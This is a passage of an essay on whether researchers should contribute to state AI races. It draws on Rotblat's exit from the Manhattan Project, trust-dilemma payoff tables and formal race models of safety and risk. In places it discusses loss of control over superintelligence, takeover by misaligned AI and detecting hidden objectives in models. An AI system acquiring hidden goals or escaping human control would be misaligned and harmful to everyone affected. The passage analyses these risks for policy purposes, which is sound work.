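Safety work can raise risk even if everybody uses the words correctly, because people use a system more when it fails less. The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. Suppose a system for identifying targets is wrong one time in 100, and a wary army uses it 1,000 times a year, which gives ten mistakes. Researchers cut the error rate to one in 1,000, commanders come to trust the system, and they use it 50,000 times. It now makes 50 mistakes a year, though soldiers working without it might have made more. For catastrophic risk, the greater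 worry is that commanders hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept, such as judging whether a missile warning is real. (Formal models of AI races also find that better safety knowledge can raise the total risk.)

Anthropic, for example, refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons partly because today's AI isn't reliable enough. If the reliability research that Amodei offered the Pentagon succeeded, that reason would disappear, although his fear of leaving too few "fingers on the button" would remain.

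Defenders of safety work can reply that this assumes unreliability is holding the military back. If officials will deploy a system whatever its flaws, as Hegseth's memorandum suggests, then fixing the flaws prevents accidents without speeding up deployment. Both sides could be right about different systems. A chatbot for drafting memos will spread through the Pentagon anyway, so making it more accurate is probably harmless. Commanders have stronger reasons to hold back a weapon that might fire on their own troops, so a researcher who fixes that fault may cause the weapon to be deployed.

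Safety work is least exposed to this objection when it can produce a reason to wait. Testing can do this if someone sets the threshold beforehand for a specific use, and if a failed test delays deployment. Khlaaf and Myers West want something close to this, with elected and civic bodies setting the thresholds and engineers testing against them. Protecting a model's weights from theft is also fairly safe from the objection. Research on detecting hidden objectives is probably worthwhile if the researcher can publish it, although a programme might still treat a clean result as permission to go faster. Work to make a particular weapon more dependable is the most exposed.

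By that standard, two people with the same job title can do very different work. A tester at an institute that can only advise should ask when one of its findings last delayed a release.

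## The case for refusing to help

People who refuse to help doubt that a government in an AI race will respect a supplier's red lines or pause when a system fails a safety test. Some also think the reasoning behind the race is wrong, so even a careful contributor would be helping her country make a mistake.

### Why Joseph Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, found in early 1939 that atoms give off neutrons when they split, and realised that a bomb might be possible. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he agonised for months over whether to work on one. That August he visited his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein saw nothing wrong with the general idea and left the decision to Rotblat's conscience, but said he wouldn't do the work himself. Germany overran Poland within weeks. Rotblat concluded that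 the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and took a research plan to James Chadwick, the physicist who had invited him to Liverpool.

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos in January 1944. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) explains why he left. In the extract that a nuclear museum calls *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany at the time. The physicist Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, sometimes stayed to discuss the arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat could also see how much money and labour the Americans needed, and he doubted that Germany could match that effort during a war.

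In October, Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. With that, Rotblat wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat's case shows that a reason to help can stop applying while the work goes on. Many of his colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, but they stayed for other reasons. Some wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

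Someone who joins an American programme today because China might build superintelligence first is in a similar position. She should decide in advance what evidence would show that China isn't trying, and ask whether she would ever see it. Rotblat learned about Germany early only because Chadwick had access to high-level intelligence. The historian who interviewed him in 1989 was surprised that anybody at Los Alamos had known by October 1944.

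Rotblat's story doesn't show that he was wrong to join. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not promise to act differently in a similar situation. His departure also didn't stop the bomb. The laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he keep his reason for leaving secret, so he told colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland, and his real reason could not prompt any of them to reconsider.

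### The Manhattan Trap

Rotblat left when he learned that the rival wasn't racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing is a mistake even if the rival might race too. They accept the premises of people who want to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. They then consider what else those premises imply.

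The advantage has to arrive suddenly, because if it grew slowly, rivals would keep up or step in. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities isn't at America's mercy. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these conditions.

The danger of war comes from the threat to deterrence. If China's leaders believed that an American project would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a strong reason to attack it first. They might use cyber-attacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war would stay limited. A country could escape this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence means, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. Rivals who didn't understand superintelligence wouldn't be racing, so the country would have no race to win.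 Construction, power use and supply chains would probably reveal a secret project. Rivals would expect to win only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

Better security doesn't remove the danger. China can keep up if it can steal the American model, but it has more reason to attack if it can't. This counts against helping to protect a model's weights, which otherwise looks like one of the safest ways to contribute.

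Aschenbrenner largely agrees with his critics that there will be a strong temptation to strike first. But a government that cares most about survival also has good reason not to bomb a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were falling behind regularly used military force, though players have much less to lose than a government does.

The danger of losing control follows from the same premise about military advantage. A system that could overwhelm every army on Earth could also overwhelm the country that built it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave researchers very little time to develop new ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on earlier models might fail. Katzke and Futerman claim that loss of control is more likely, and would be worse, if the racers are right about how powerful superintelligence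 will be. They take no position on how likely it is overall.

The danger of concentrated power remains even if the system obeys perfectly. Whoever controls a weapon that can defeat China can also defeat the rest of the United States, which would make a coup much easier. A project that has to move quickly and in secret also leaves voters and legislators little chance to set limits in advance. This is a serious problem for people whose reason for helping is that their state is accountable, since building the system could destroy that accountability. They could still answer that an American government with weakened checks would be better than a foreign dictatorship with none.

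A state benefits from winning only if it avoids all three dangers. If it had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each one (an invented figure), its chance of avoiding all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

### Why it may not be a prisoner's dilemma

Someone could accept all this and still think a race is inevitable, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the racers' view in this form. With America and China as the players, their table looks like this (higher numbers are better):

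| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3 each | America 0, China 4 |
| **America races** | America 4, China 0 | 2 each |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. America therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and China faces the same payoffs. If both race, they get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back.

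Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers make winning alone much less attractive. They call the result a trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10 each | America 0, China 2 |
| **America races** | America 2, China 0 | 1 each |

In a trust dilemma, America should still race if China does, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. But if China holds back, America should too, because 10 is better than 2. A promise from China to stop is therefore enough to make America stop as well, if America believes it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would only give America a chance to get ahead.

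The table also shows how much trust holding back requires. Suppose the American government thinks there is a chance *p* that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to America and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections that are far from perfect could still prevent a race.

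The 11 per cent figure depends on illustrative numbers, so it isn't an estimate. But changing the numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. If American leaders were confident that they could control superintelligence and keep their institutions, they might value winning alone at 9.5 instead of 2. They would then need to be at least 67 per cent sure that China would hold back before doing so themselves. If they valued winning alone above 10, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma again, and no assurance from China would persuade them to hold back. A government that dismisses the danger of losing control won't recognise a trust dilemma, even if it is in one.

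### Doubts about the premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting the racers' premises. They describe five routes to catastrophe and point out that solving alignment would directly close only one, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. That would leave open deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that societies can't absorb, and a gradual handover of power to machines.

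They also argue that a race makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further or release, which helps only if somebody can then stop. A race makes stopping harder and leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. These are reasons to doubt that contributing only safety work can make a race safe.

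Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner of a race would dominate. A state with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's systems, but not one that is only a step or two behind. To dominate, it might need a lead of fifteen steps, and its rivals wouldn't wait for it to get that far ahead. They could copy the leader's models by training on their outputs, steal the weights or sabotage the data centres. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on one five-level security scale, where only the highest level keeps out a determined state. An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead very quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and no state would dominate if control were lost.

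They also doubted, in July 2025, that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their models' weights. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was racing. American officials have since talked much more about winning, but they have not started a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If China isn't racing, a contributor who joins to beat it is in the same position as Rotblat by late 1944, except that she may also help start the race she fears.

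They revise the racers' table in three steps. Each column below gives the value of the four possible outcomes for one state:

| Outcome for one state | Racers' view | Add the dangers of racing | Doubt that the winner dominates | Add the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

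The last column is another trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but the order is enough to show which step matters most. Before they add cooperation, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race, so a cautious government would still race. Their conclusion depends on the last step, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps of war. They give several reasons to think cooperation is possible, but leave aside how likely it is.

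### If a rival races anyway, or nobody can check

In the final version of both tables, a state whose rival is certain to race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't endorse this conclusion, and say that certainty is unrealistic because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Whether rivals respond this way is an empirical question. Katzke and Futerman offer an example in which racing is rational. Suppose America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and that the result would be equally bad whether or not China can control the system. A government that puts its own survival first will accept the 10 per cent risk.

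A contributor may judge the outcomes differently from that government. She may think domination by a rival would be terrible but human extinction far worse. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, thought slavery under the Nazis was better than risking the end of humanity. If mutual racing were worth −1 in the tables instead of 1, holding back would be best whatever the rival did. A contributor who shares Compton's ranking can therefore have good reason to refuse even when her government has a coherent reason to race. She still has to show that the race carries a real risk of extinction and that her help would add to it.

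Verifying restraint is a more practical problem. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they inspect. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most weapons, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on it until somebody builds it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks.

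The data centres are probably the weakest part of this argument. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden system or serving a popular chatbot. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. A sudden military advantage would also leave inspectors less time to catch a cheat. Their best answer is that cheating brings its own dangers, but those dangers deter only leaders who take them seriously.

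If inspections failed, states could try to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, as the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but they don't decide whether states should try it. They worry that better defences would rule out quiet sabotage and leave missiles as the only option, and that a government might fire on a data centre it had misidentified.

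### Bengio's call to leave

Both papers advise governments, so they don't settle what a researcher should do if her government ignores the advice. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (Bengio, 2026).

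He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejects the argument that America must build self-improving AI before China does. In his view, neither country is prepared to build it safely, and none of the companies is either. He admits that he ignored such warnings for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved.

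Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. But people with different plans have reached similar conclusions. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was joining METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, because competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

Scott Alexander has made a prominent case against such departures as the main strategy. He still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges while disagreeing with him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants to leave room for careful companies to build powerful AI well before anyone else, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in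 practice this is the same plan as the national race, because the good side hurries to build something dangerous so that it has time to be careful later. That seems fair, and both plans have the same weakness, since they depend on somebody using the lead as promised.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, has a better answer, because it doesn't depend on anyone winning. He argues that if a cautious researcher turns down an alignment job, an equally talented person who doesn't care about catastrophe will take it. How often this happens is an empirical question. He also thinks people have more influence inside a company, and that an employee who resigns gets more attention than someone who never applied. He advises researchers to publish their red lines before they start.

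The claim about influence calls for caution. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that funders, shared offices and career incentives draw AI safety researchers towards the companies and make junior ones reluctant to criticise them. People in that position may overestimate how much they can change from inside. But Halberstadt's advice about red lines is good, and would have helped Rotblat. If he had told his colleagues when he arrived that he would leave once Germany was out of the race, they would have understood why he went, whatever official story he had to give.

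Bengio's letter is about companies, and he isn't opposed to working with governments. His nonprofit, LawZero, received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wants treaties and safeguards like those for nuclear arms. His claim that neither America nor China can build self-improving AI safely would still apply fully to a state superintelligence project, though his complaint about commercial pressure doesn't apply to a government laboratory with nothing to sell. Secrecy would also make it harder to follow Halberstadt's recommendation, since someone with a security clearance may be free to resign but not to explain why.

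The case for refusal is much weaker for the doctoral student with her battery simulations. Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence, and say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to build superintelligence. The case is weaker still for people who would help governments check on each other. An agreement to hold back would need engineers who can work out what a data centre is training without learning its owner's military secrets, and governments would have to employ many of them.

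## What added capability does to a race: the models

People who want to help their government and people who refuse make opposite predictions about what happens when one side in a race gets stronger. Suppose an engineer in an American programme finds a way to train models faster. Her government might use the time saved for testing, or it might not. The Chinese government might give up, or it might double its budget. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races. These models show what would have to be true for her work to make a catastrophe less likely, though they can't be used to forecast what the two governments will do.

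### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, and most later models build on it. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − *s*.

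A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The result also depends on information. Teams may know everybody's capability, only their own, or not even that. When they know everybody's, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, but then it has only about that chance of avoiding disaster. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Accepting defeat is at least as good whenever *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader picks exactly that level:

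risk of disaster = 1 − Δ/*e* (or zero, once the gap is as large as *e*)

| Gap | Risk if enmity is 0.5 | Risk if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Before the race, nobody knows how large the gap will be. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(*n* + 1). As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the formula, the average risk when µ is smaller than *e* is

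average risk = 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1))

With two teams, an enmity (*e*) of 1 and µ at 0.5, the average risk is 83 per cent. With five teams it is 92 per cent, because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. When µ is larger than *e*, some gaps between the two are wide enough for total safety, and the formula for average risk gains an extra term, (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

In this model, if the engineer adds 0.1 to the leader's capability when enmity is 0.5, the risk falls by 20 percentage points. If she adds it to the runner-up's capability instead, the risk rises by the same amount, unless the runner-up overtakes the leader. Publishing a result that helps both equally leaves the risk unchanged. This is a formal version of Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety work.

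But the leader in this model gains nothing from finishing further ahead than it needs to, so it always uses its whole lead for precautions. The model also holds enmity fixed, though a military programme may well make a rival more hostile. Suppose her work widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.25, but the rival becomes so afraid of losing that enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The risk then goes up from 50 to 58 per cent.

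By the same formula, sharing the gains can lower the risk. Bova and colleagues studied companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. If every company values the donations as much as its own profits, a promise to give away half the prize cuts enmity by half. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, that would lower the risk from 75 to 50 per cent. Amodei's idea of offering other countries a share of the benefits could work the same way, provided they believed the offer.

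Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, the risk is 50 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67 per cent if everybody knows everyone's. An intelligence analyst who reports that a rival is close behind could therefore lead her own government to take fewer safety precautions.

These teams choose their safety level once and never revise it, so their case doesn't show that secrecy is safer in general. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in their model, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and reacts. The paper is about profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

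### When safer technology leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) explains how a safety researcher's attempt to avoid this trade-off can backfire, even if the researcher makes a system less dangerous without making it slower or weaker.

In their model, two states decide in each round whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that keeps learning may eventually master the technology and deploy it without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

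One of their examples sets enmity at 0.3 and gives the weaker version a 5 per cent chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. When the two states are level and neither has yet mastered the technology, both use the weaker version if the powerful one has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that the race eventually ends in disaster is then about 9 per cent.

If researchers cut the powerful version's risk from 22 to 19 per cent, both states switch to it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 20 per cent. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to roughly 8 per cent to make the world as safe as it was without their help. This effect is called risk compensation, in which people offset some or all of a safety improvement by behaving less carefully.

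Stafford and colleagues prove that making the powerful version safer can raise the overall risk between level rivals under two conditions. The weaker version must have a middling chance of deciding the race, and its own risk must be low enough. States then stick with the weaker version as long as the powerful version's risk is above a threshold, so a safety improvement that leaves it above the threshold changes nothing. An improvement that brings it just below the threshold makes states switch to the powerful version, and the overall risk jumps. Every further improvement lowers the overall risk. Their calculations suggest that the same pattern holds when one state is ahead.

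Hostility raises the threshold. If enmity in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the threshold would be about a third. A researcher who cut the powerful version's risk from 30 to 25 per cent would then do some good, because hostile states would be using that version anyway. At an enmity of 0.3, the same work would have no effect. Modest safety work is therefore more likely to help in a hostile race, although that race is still more dangerous.

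If fear of an accident is holding a government back, a researcher could withhold partial results until they substantially reduce the danger. Stafford and his co-authors also suggest that researchers could work on making a less powerful version safer, to give states a reason to keep using it.

The kind of safety progress matters too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as researchers learn more. If overshooting the threshold isn't very dangerous, both firms race for ever. If it is dangerous enough, they slow down to the pace at which the threshold rises. Faster growth in the threshold favours restraint, but making overshooting less deadly favours racing. On this reading, a method that keeps more capable systems under control should encourage caution, while an emergency measure that only limits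 the damage from an uncontrolled system could encourage racing.

### A rival that is behind but still capable

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that when everyone's capability is known, a close race is always the most dangerous kind. Stafford and his co-authors find that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous. A state far behind may have no chance of winning and give up, but one only somewhat behind may be able to win by deploying a system it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely.

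Whether a close race is riskier than one with a clear leader depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weaker technology decides the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. If this product is high, the state that is behind gambles, and the risk falls when it catches up. If the product is middling, the state that is behind waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. If the product is no more than twice the risk of the cautious option, neither state deploys anything until the technology is safe. The proof covers cases in which the cautious option has little risk, the bold option has moderate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough.

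So the engineer can't assume that widening her country's lead is safe. A wider lead over a hostile and capable rival might push that rival to gamble, and a still wider one might make it give up. Helping the rival catch up could reduce the risk in some cases. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this result as a general reason to help one side, and think reducing enmity may be a better approach. In their model, lower enmity never raises the overall risk.

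### When a leader would rather pause

All of these models assume that a disaster is at least as bad as losing, but none lets it be many times worse than winning is good. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add that possibility. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. Four quantities decide what they do:

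- **The gap**, Δ, is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- **The winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of lost control**, *C*, measures how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with how good a safe win would be. At *C* = 2, it is twice as bad.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, covers doubts about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less the gap says about who will win.

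If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). With σ at 0.1, a gap (Δ) of 0.1 gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 0.2 gives it 88 per cent. A state that races while the other pauses improves its odds of winning, but a state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

That 15 per cent is an assumption, although Roussel and his co-authors base it on surveys. Between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, and an earlier survey found a combined 31 per cent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. These surveys asked about advanced AI in general, so they don't measure how much racing adds to the danger. In the model, a state that pauses and still wins also faces no risk.

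The two states can end up in four situations. In "Preemption", racing is the only stable outcome. In "Trust", they will both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the model's formulas give these ranges for the cost of lost control, *C*:

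| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A contribution to the frontrunner widens its lead. The frontrunner becomes more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway, and the laggard becomes less willing, since pausing probably means losing. A contribution to the laggard has the opposite effect on both.

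The effect of helping one state depends on how far apart the two states start. Suppose both governments put the harm from lost control at 2. If they are level, they can both pause as long as each trusts the other. If help for one side opens a gap of 0.1, they can no longer both pause, and both race, with a 15 per cent risk of lost control. If more help for the same side widens the gap to 0.2, the frontrunner pauses alone. The laggard then has about a 38 per cent chance of winning, so the risk is 15 per cent of 38 per cent, or about 6 per cent. Helping the laggard then would restart the race and bring the risk back to 15 per cent.

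Evidence that persuades both governments of the danger is more dependable, because it raises their estimate of *C*, and a higher *C* only ever moves them to the right in the table. At a gap of 0.1, they race if they put *C* at 2 and pause if they put it at 5. A researcher in either country could therefore do more good by showing convincingly that control might fail than by building a better model.

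Roussel and colleagues think governments have been moving in this direction, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. Hegseth's memorandum on military AI suggests the opposite. A government can fund a safety institute and still plan as if *C* were low.

### Whether slower progress lowers the total risk

The race models above mostly place the danger at the moment when a state deploys a system or finishes the race. But a powerful system can also be dangerous for as long as people use it, and slower progress lengthens that time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates this danger from the danger of each step to a stronger system. By itself, going slowly increases the danger from use and leaves the danger from the steps unchanged, so it lowers the total risk only if researchers use the time to learn enough about safety.

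*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the two effects in a model of the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Around that speed, the knowledge gained in an extra month cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by about 0.11, while the longer exposure adds less than 0.03. Delay therefore lowers the risk considerably in this scenario, though it would only raise the risk if safety research produced no knowledge.

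Risk compensation appears here too, but it is weaker. If safety research became a quarter more productive and competing companies kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In the model they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. The risk can jump in *Safety Not Guaranteed* because the states there have to switch from one version of a technology to another, whereas the companies here can adjust their speed gradually.

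Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country six months behind the leader. The rival races throughout, except when both countries pause:

| What the leader does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% |
| Slows down to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% |
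| Pauses for 12 months together with the rival, and both work on safety | 27% |

A pause without safety research achieves little. The ceiling makes matters worse because it slows the leader when its systems are already very capable. The rival then catches up, so there are two highly dangerous programmes instead of one.

A six-month lead allows a pause of 12 months because the rival initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the rival gradually runs out of ideas to copy. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would allow a pause of about 15 months. The risk would fall from 29 to 25 per cent if the leader still paused for only 12 months, and to 18 per cent if it used all the extra time. An engineer who stops leaks reduces the risk in both cases, but more than half of the possible reduction depends on her government using the extra time to pause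 for longer.

In these results, most of the benefit of leading depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other country's programme, for example by using its AI for defence. If the rival instead carries on to the finish, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk from 99 to 94 per cent.

### A worked example

A much simpler calculation is enough to show how a contribution, a rival's response and the leader's behaviour combine. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent, less 2 percentage points for each month of lead that the leader spends on safety:

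risk = 30 − 2 × (share of the lead spent on safety) × (lead in months)

The leader is 6 months ahead and spends half of its lead, or 3 months, on safety, which lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 24 per cent. The engineer's work then adds 2 months to the lead. With a lead of 8 months, the leader spends 4 on safety, and the risk falls to 22 per cent. If nothing else changes, her work has lowered the risk by 2 percentage points.

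If the rival notices and responds with a crash programme that closes 3 months of the gap, the lead shrinks to 5 months. The leader spends two and a half of those months on safety, and the risk is 25 per cent. Although her work succeeded, the risk is 1 percentage point higher than before she started.

The share of the lead that goes on safety changes the size of these effects:

| Share spent on safety | Before (6 months) | With her work (8 months) | After the rival responds (5 months) |
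|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A quarter | 27% | 26% | 27.5% |
| Half | 24% | 22% | 25% |
| All | 18% | 14% | 20% |

If the leading government spends none of its lead on safety, the contributor's work makes no difference to the risk in this example, whatever the rival does. If the government spends any other fixed share, she lowers the risk when the rival closes less than 2 months of the gap and raises it when the rival closes more. A government that spends a larger share on safety gains more from her work but also loses more from the rival's response.

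The share of the lead spent on safety may not stay fixed, though. A government with an 8-month lead might feel secure and spend only a quarter of it on safety. The risk would then be 26 per cent, up from the original 24, even if the rival did not respond. A frightened government might spend a larger share. With a 5-month lead, it would have to spend 60 per cent on safety to bring the risk back to 24 per cent.

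Her work could also raise the starting risk of 30 per cent, because faster training brings dangerous systems closer. If the starting risk rose to 33 per cent, an 8-month lead with half of it spent on safety would reduce the risk to 25 per cent. She would then have made the risk slightly worse, even though her country was further ahead.

### What the models assume and cannot show

The results depend on the leader using its advantage to improve safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader automatically spends its advantage on precautions, and Gan chooses the leader's policy for the comparisons. A government that follows Hegseth's view that speed wins is more like the leader in the top row of the worked example, who spends nothing on precautions.

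Each model also treats a country as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that real policy comes from many people with their own interests, and that a party facing an election may prefer a quick success to a safer world. A warning from a government's own scientists might never reach the person who decides whether to pause.

The models leave out some of the worst things a lead could cause. None of them includes the bombing of the leader's data centres by a losing state, although Katzke and Futerman think a large lead could provoke that. They also omit a coup by whoever controls the winning system. So even if a bigger lead lowers the risk of an accident in a model, it may raise the risk of war or lasting tyranny by more.

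These models usually represent capability as a single number, which rarely captures what a contribution to a real programme does. The doctoral student's battery simulations might add nothing to her country's position in a race to superintelligence. A chip designer's work might greatly improve both countries' positions if the design leaks. Someone has to judge what a piece of work would do before applying the formulas to it.

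Models in which states suddenly change course are also hard to apply to one engineer's work. Her work will almost never be what takes a government across a threshold, but if it were, the effect could be large. With invented numbers, if her work has a one-in-a-million chance of raising the risk from 6 per cent to 15 per cent, it adds 9 in 100 million to the expected risk. But this calculation depends on the probability that her work is decisive, which no model can supply.

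The formulas are most useful for showing which facts matter. In the models of Armstrong, Stafford and Roussel, a smaller loss from coming second makes dangerous racing less attractive, and this result is more consistent than any result about the size of the lead. A contributor who can make a programme look less like a bid for domination can therefore be more confident of helping than one who makes it more powerful. But none of these models can show how particular governments would behave, such as whether Beijing would answer two months of American progress with three of its own, or whether Washington would use the time it gained.

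## Whether rival states react, and whether it matters who leads

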